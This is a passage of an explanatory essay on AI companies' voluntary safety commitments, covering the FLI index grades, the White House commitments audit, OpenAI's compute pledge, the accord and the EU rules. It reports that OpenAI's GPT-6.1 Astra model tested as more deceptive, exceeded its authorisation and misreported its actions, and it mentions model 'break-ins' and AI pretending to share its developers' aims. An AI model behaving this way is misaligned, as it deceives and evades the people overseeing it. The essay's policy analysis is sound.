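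An if-then commitment resembles the translator's if-then plan, but its cue is much easier to miss. She knows when she has sat down at her desk with coffee, but a company has to test for a dangerous capability, and a poor test may not find it. In the weapon example, the most direct test is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a related but harmless task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of the nine companies it examined had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed.

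Companies can also change the conditions under which they have promised to act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and now promises to consider pausing, depending partly on what they do.

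A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that companies act on the triggers people would have chosen a few years ago. In 2020, it argues, people might well have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and AI models have since done both. But people in 2020 knew less and might have picked a behaviour that turned out to matter little. A company that learns this should change its trigger. If it does so just as its model reaches the trigger, though, it will struggle to show that it learned something and didn't simply want to go ahead. Requiring approval from someone outside the company would make the change more convincing.

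### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers, averaged them within each of six areas, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall grade.

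| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The existential safety grade covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as well as its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Even a D+ therefore overstates how good the plans are. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest only because of their own safety research and their support for outside research.

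The reviewers' comments on safety frameworks partly answer the five questions. Five of the nine companies have published a framework, and these at least name some actions. For "by when", the companies give a capability threshold instead of a date. That would be fine if the thresholds were clear, but companies rarely attach numbers to them. The index is little help on resources because none of its indicators measures how much money or computing power a company sets aside for its own safety work.

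AI companies differ in how clearly they assign responsibility for safety decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives, and xAI has defined no decision-maker. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests to show that the work was done.

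Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute that publishes the index has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A reviewer who thinks nobody should be building superhuman AI yet is unlikely to give a high grade to a plan for building it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to run, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

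The institute admits that it can't always tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. Its letter grades may be especially unfair to Chinese companies, which must follow binding regulations and have less reason to publish voluntary promises. The grades therefore deserve less trust than the specific findings behind them, such as whether a company has published a framework, which anyone can check.

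### An audit of the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, searched each company's public documents for evidence, and gave a point only where they found enough. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

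The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals these can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.)

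A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Some of the 16 companies also don't train large models themselves. High scores can overstate what companies did. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them earned those points because they made no models that generate either.

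Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. They blame much of the uncertainty on the wording. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", which is vague in the same way as "get involved" in the office worker's first plan. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show it had been met, and that companies publicly report what they have done, for example after six months.

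### A pledge to spend and a decision to wait

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise. It announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. ("Compute" means computing power, the resource AI researchers most often run short of.) OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. The pledge specified an action, a date, resources and the people responsible, but OpenAI published no way to check whether the team received the computing power.

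In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down requests for more, citing people familiar with the team's work. Leike had already written that his team was sometimes struggling for computing power. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, and OpenAI told US senators that it had never meant the pledge for one team alone.

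OpenAI is right that the original announcement didn't promise all the computing power to a single team. But it did say what the power was for, and "safety efforts" could also include stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice today. Former staff may have had grievances, and outsiders can't tell who is right without a published account of how the company used its computers.

Two other features of the pledge made it easy to put off. Sutskever and Leike were responsible for the work but didn't control the computers, so they had to keep asking for computing time. The pledge also set no milestones within its four years, so the company could give the team nothing in one quarter and still keep its promise later.

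By contrast, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI lost some improvements by shelving the model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, for example.

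This is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a product at a company under heavy competition, but weaker evidence that companies will put safety before profit. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. As The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts, the decision followed a summer of break-ins by its models, and another could have badly hurt the company. OpenAI also had to wait only until November for a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra.

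Still, OpenAI had to decide on a particular day whether to release the model, with test results in hand and a head of safety who could say that it had failed. Under the computing pledge, the 2023 team got less computing power than it expected without anyone ever having to make such a decision.

### What governments have promised

The day after reporters learned that OpenAI had shelved the model, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of protection, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an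 independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is one page long and has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what it covers or had promised to. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) sees a bigger change on the government's side, because officials had distrusted the groups best placed to carry out such audits.

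The companies set some important dates only two months later. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet. These dates improve on an accord that had looked much like the 2023 commitments. But the companies still have no common auditor or testing method, so one could meet its commitment with a strict auditor and another with a lenient one.

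The government's own preparations are at an earlier stage. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to write a report for the president.

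Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will examine risks to banking, energy, transport, food and water, and whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Her objection matters because a task force created by a president may not outlast that president's term. Even an excellent report from the task force will leave the government roughly where Britain was after Exercise Cygnus, with a list of lessons that someone still has to act on.

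China already requires companies to register certain algorithms and assess the safety of some services before launch. The Future of Life Institute puts the maximum fines at 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. Saying it will speed up legislation doesn't commit China to a date, but its first AI laws did come ahead of schedule.

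The European Union has published deadlines for companies to make a first report of serious incidents involving their AI models. Under its 2025 code of practice, a company has two days to notify the authorities after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind it, requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay and allows fines. A company that has signed therefore knows from the first day of an emergency how soon it has to report, but the deadlines don't determine who could order a model offline or how hospitals and power companies that depended on it would cope.

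| | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force | China's November plans | EU reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action? | Controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | A report on risks and opportunities | New laws and standards | Notify the authorities of serious incidents |
| By when? | 31 December and 31 January | February 2027 | No date | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident |
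| With what resources? | Left to each company | No published budget | Existing regulators, at least for current rules | The company's staff and the EU's AI Office |
| Who is responsible? | Each company and its board | Jay Clayton | Unclear for the new laws | The company that made the model |
| What would show it was done? | An auditor's contract, but no common test | The finished report | Published laws | A report filed on time |

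Of the four, only the EU's rules answer every question, and they cover the narrowest task. This is probably because it is much easier to specify who must file a form by a set date than who must keep advanced AI under control.

### Incentives or psychology

A company that believes its product could be catastrophic may postpone precautions because it is procrastinating or because it has calculated that they would cost it too much. These cases look alike from the outside. A commitment device may help a company that is procrastinating, but one that has decided against the expense needs a law or a fine.

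Suppose an extra month of safety testing would cost a company $200 million in sales, $150 million of which would go to rivals that didn't wait. Testing would prevent some damage later, and the company cares only about the part that would fall on itself. Consider three such companies:

- The first expects testing to save it $100 million. It is perfectly patient.
- The second expects to save $220 million, but has a β of 0.8, so the future saving feels like $176 million.
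- The third doubts the danger and expects to save $10 million.

None of them tests today. They respond differently to two other offers:

| | Test now, alone | Sign a binding promise to test next year, alone | Test now if every rival must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back by competition | No | No | Yes |
| Held back by present bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubts the danger | No | No | No |

The third column separates the present-biased company from the other two, because present bias doesn't affect its choice about next year and $220 million is more than $200 million. In the last column, the cost falls to $50 million because no customers leave for a rival. All three companies also ignore the harm to everyone else, which could be billions of dollars, so even a monopoly with no present bias would test too little.

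AI companies voluntarily made promises years ahead, then retreated from them as their models improved. They may have behaved like a naive present-biased person, but a company held back by competition could have done the same. Because breaking the promises carried no fixed penalty, it could make one, enjoy the goodwill and drop it later. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to offer companies a promise that is expensive to break, such as one backed by a large deposit that they lose if they release a model above a stated threshold.

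Their stated reasons point to competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have said they would support an option to slow or pause development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. This position, which corresponds to the last column of the table, is reasonable for a company that thinks a rival would take its place. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law. But blaming a competitor is an easy excuse, so companies' responses to laws that bind their competitors are better evidence than their stated reasons.

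The companies differ on that test. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy, but found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation, and noted that OpenAI had opposed California's AI safety law. If only competition keeps a company from being careful, it should welcome a rule that also applies to its rivals. Opposing such a rule suggests that the company dislikes the burden of the precautions themselves. It could also think the particular law was badly written, or object that a state law doesn't restrict companies in China.

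Governments have a similar problem with each other. The Super Intelligence Force exists partly to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As long as China might not follow, an official with that task has a reason to go slowly on safety rules, even without present bias. If a government accepted strict limits as soon as it could verify that the other side had too, that would be evidence that rivalry is the main obstacle, whereas continued delay would make rivalry look more like an excuse.

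Some delay comes from sincere disagreement about the risks. The institute's reviewers describe Mistral as the most dismissive of extreme risks among the nine companies. If its leaders mean what they say, its F for existential safety reflects disagreement rather than procrastination, as the refusals in Auckland did. Disagreement is harder to detect when a chief executive calls the risks "very real", as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did at the White House, because the phrase could mean a 2% or a 20% chance of disaster. Companies could settle this by recording their staff's risk estimates before each release and letting an auditor compare them with what the company then did.

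Psychology seems most useful for explaining why companies neglect cheap precautions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy for employees who want to report dangers. Publishing such a policy and naming a person who can stop a release both cost little and give rivals no advantage. Everyone at a company may assume these tasks belong to someone else. If so, assigning them should get them done. But a company may also prefer not to give anyone the authority to stop a release, since that person might use it.

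The 2023 commitments suggest that profit explains more of AI companies' failure to prepare than psychology does. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies had published what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a recognised arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. Forgetfulness or weak follow-through would have affected both tasks, but a company acting in its own interest would publish what its models can do without sharing the safety information.

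The accord's first deadlines are another small test of whether the companies will carry out their plans. Hiring an auditor costs a large AI company very little, and all six signatories must do it by the same day, so a company that hasn't hired one by January can hardly blame competition. A better test is whether the companies let their auditors delay a release, since a delay costs them money. If none does, all six could hire auditors on time and still decide on releases as they did before.
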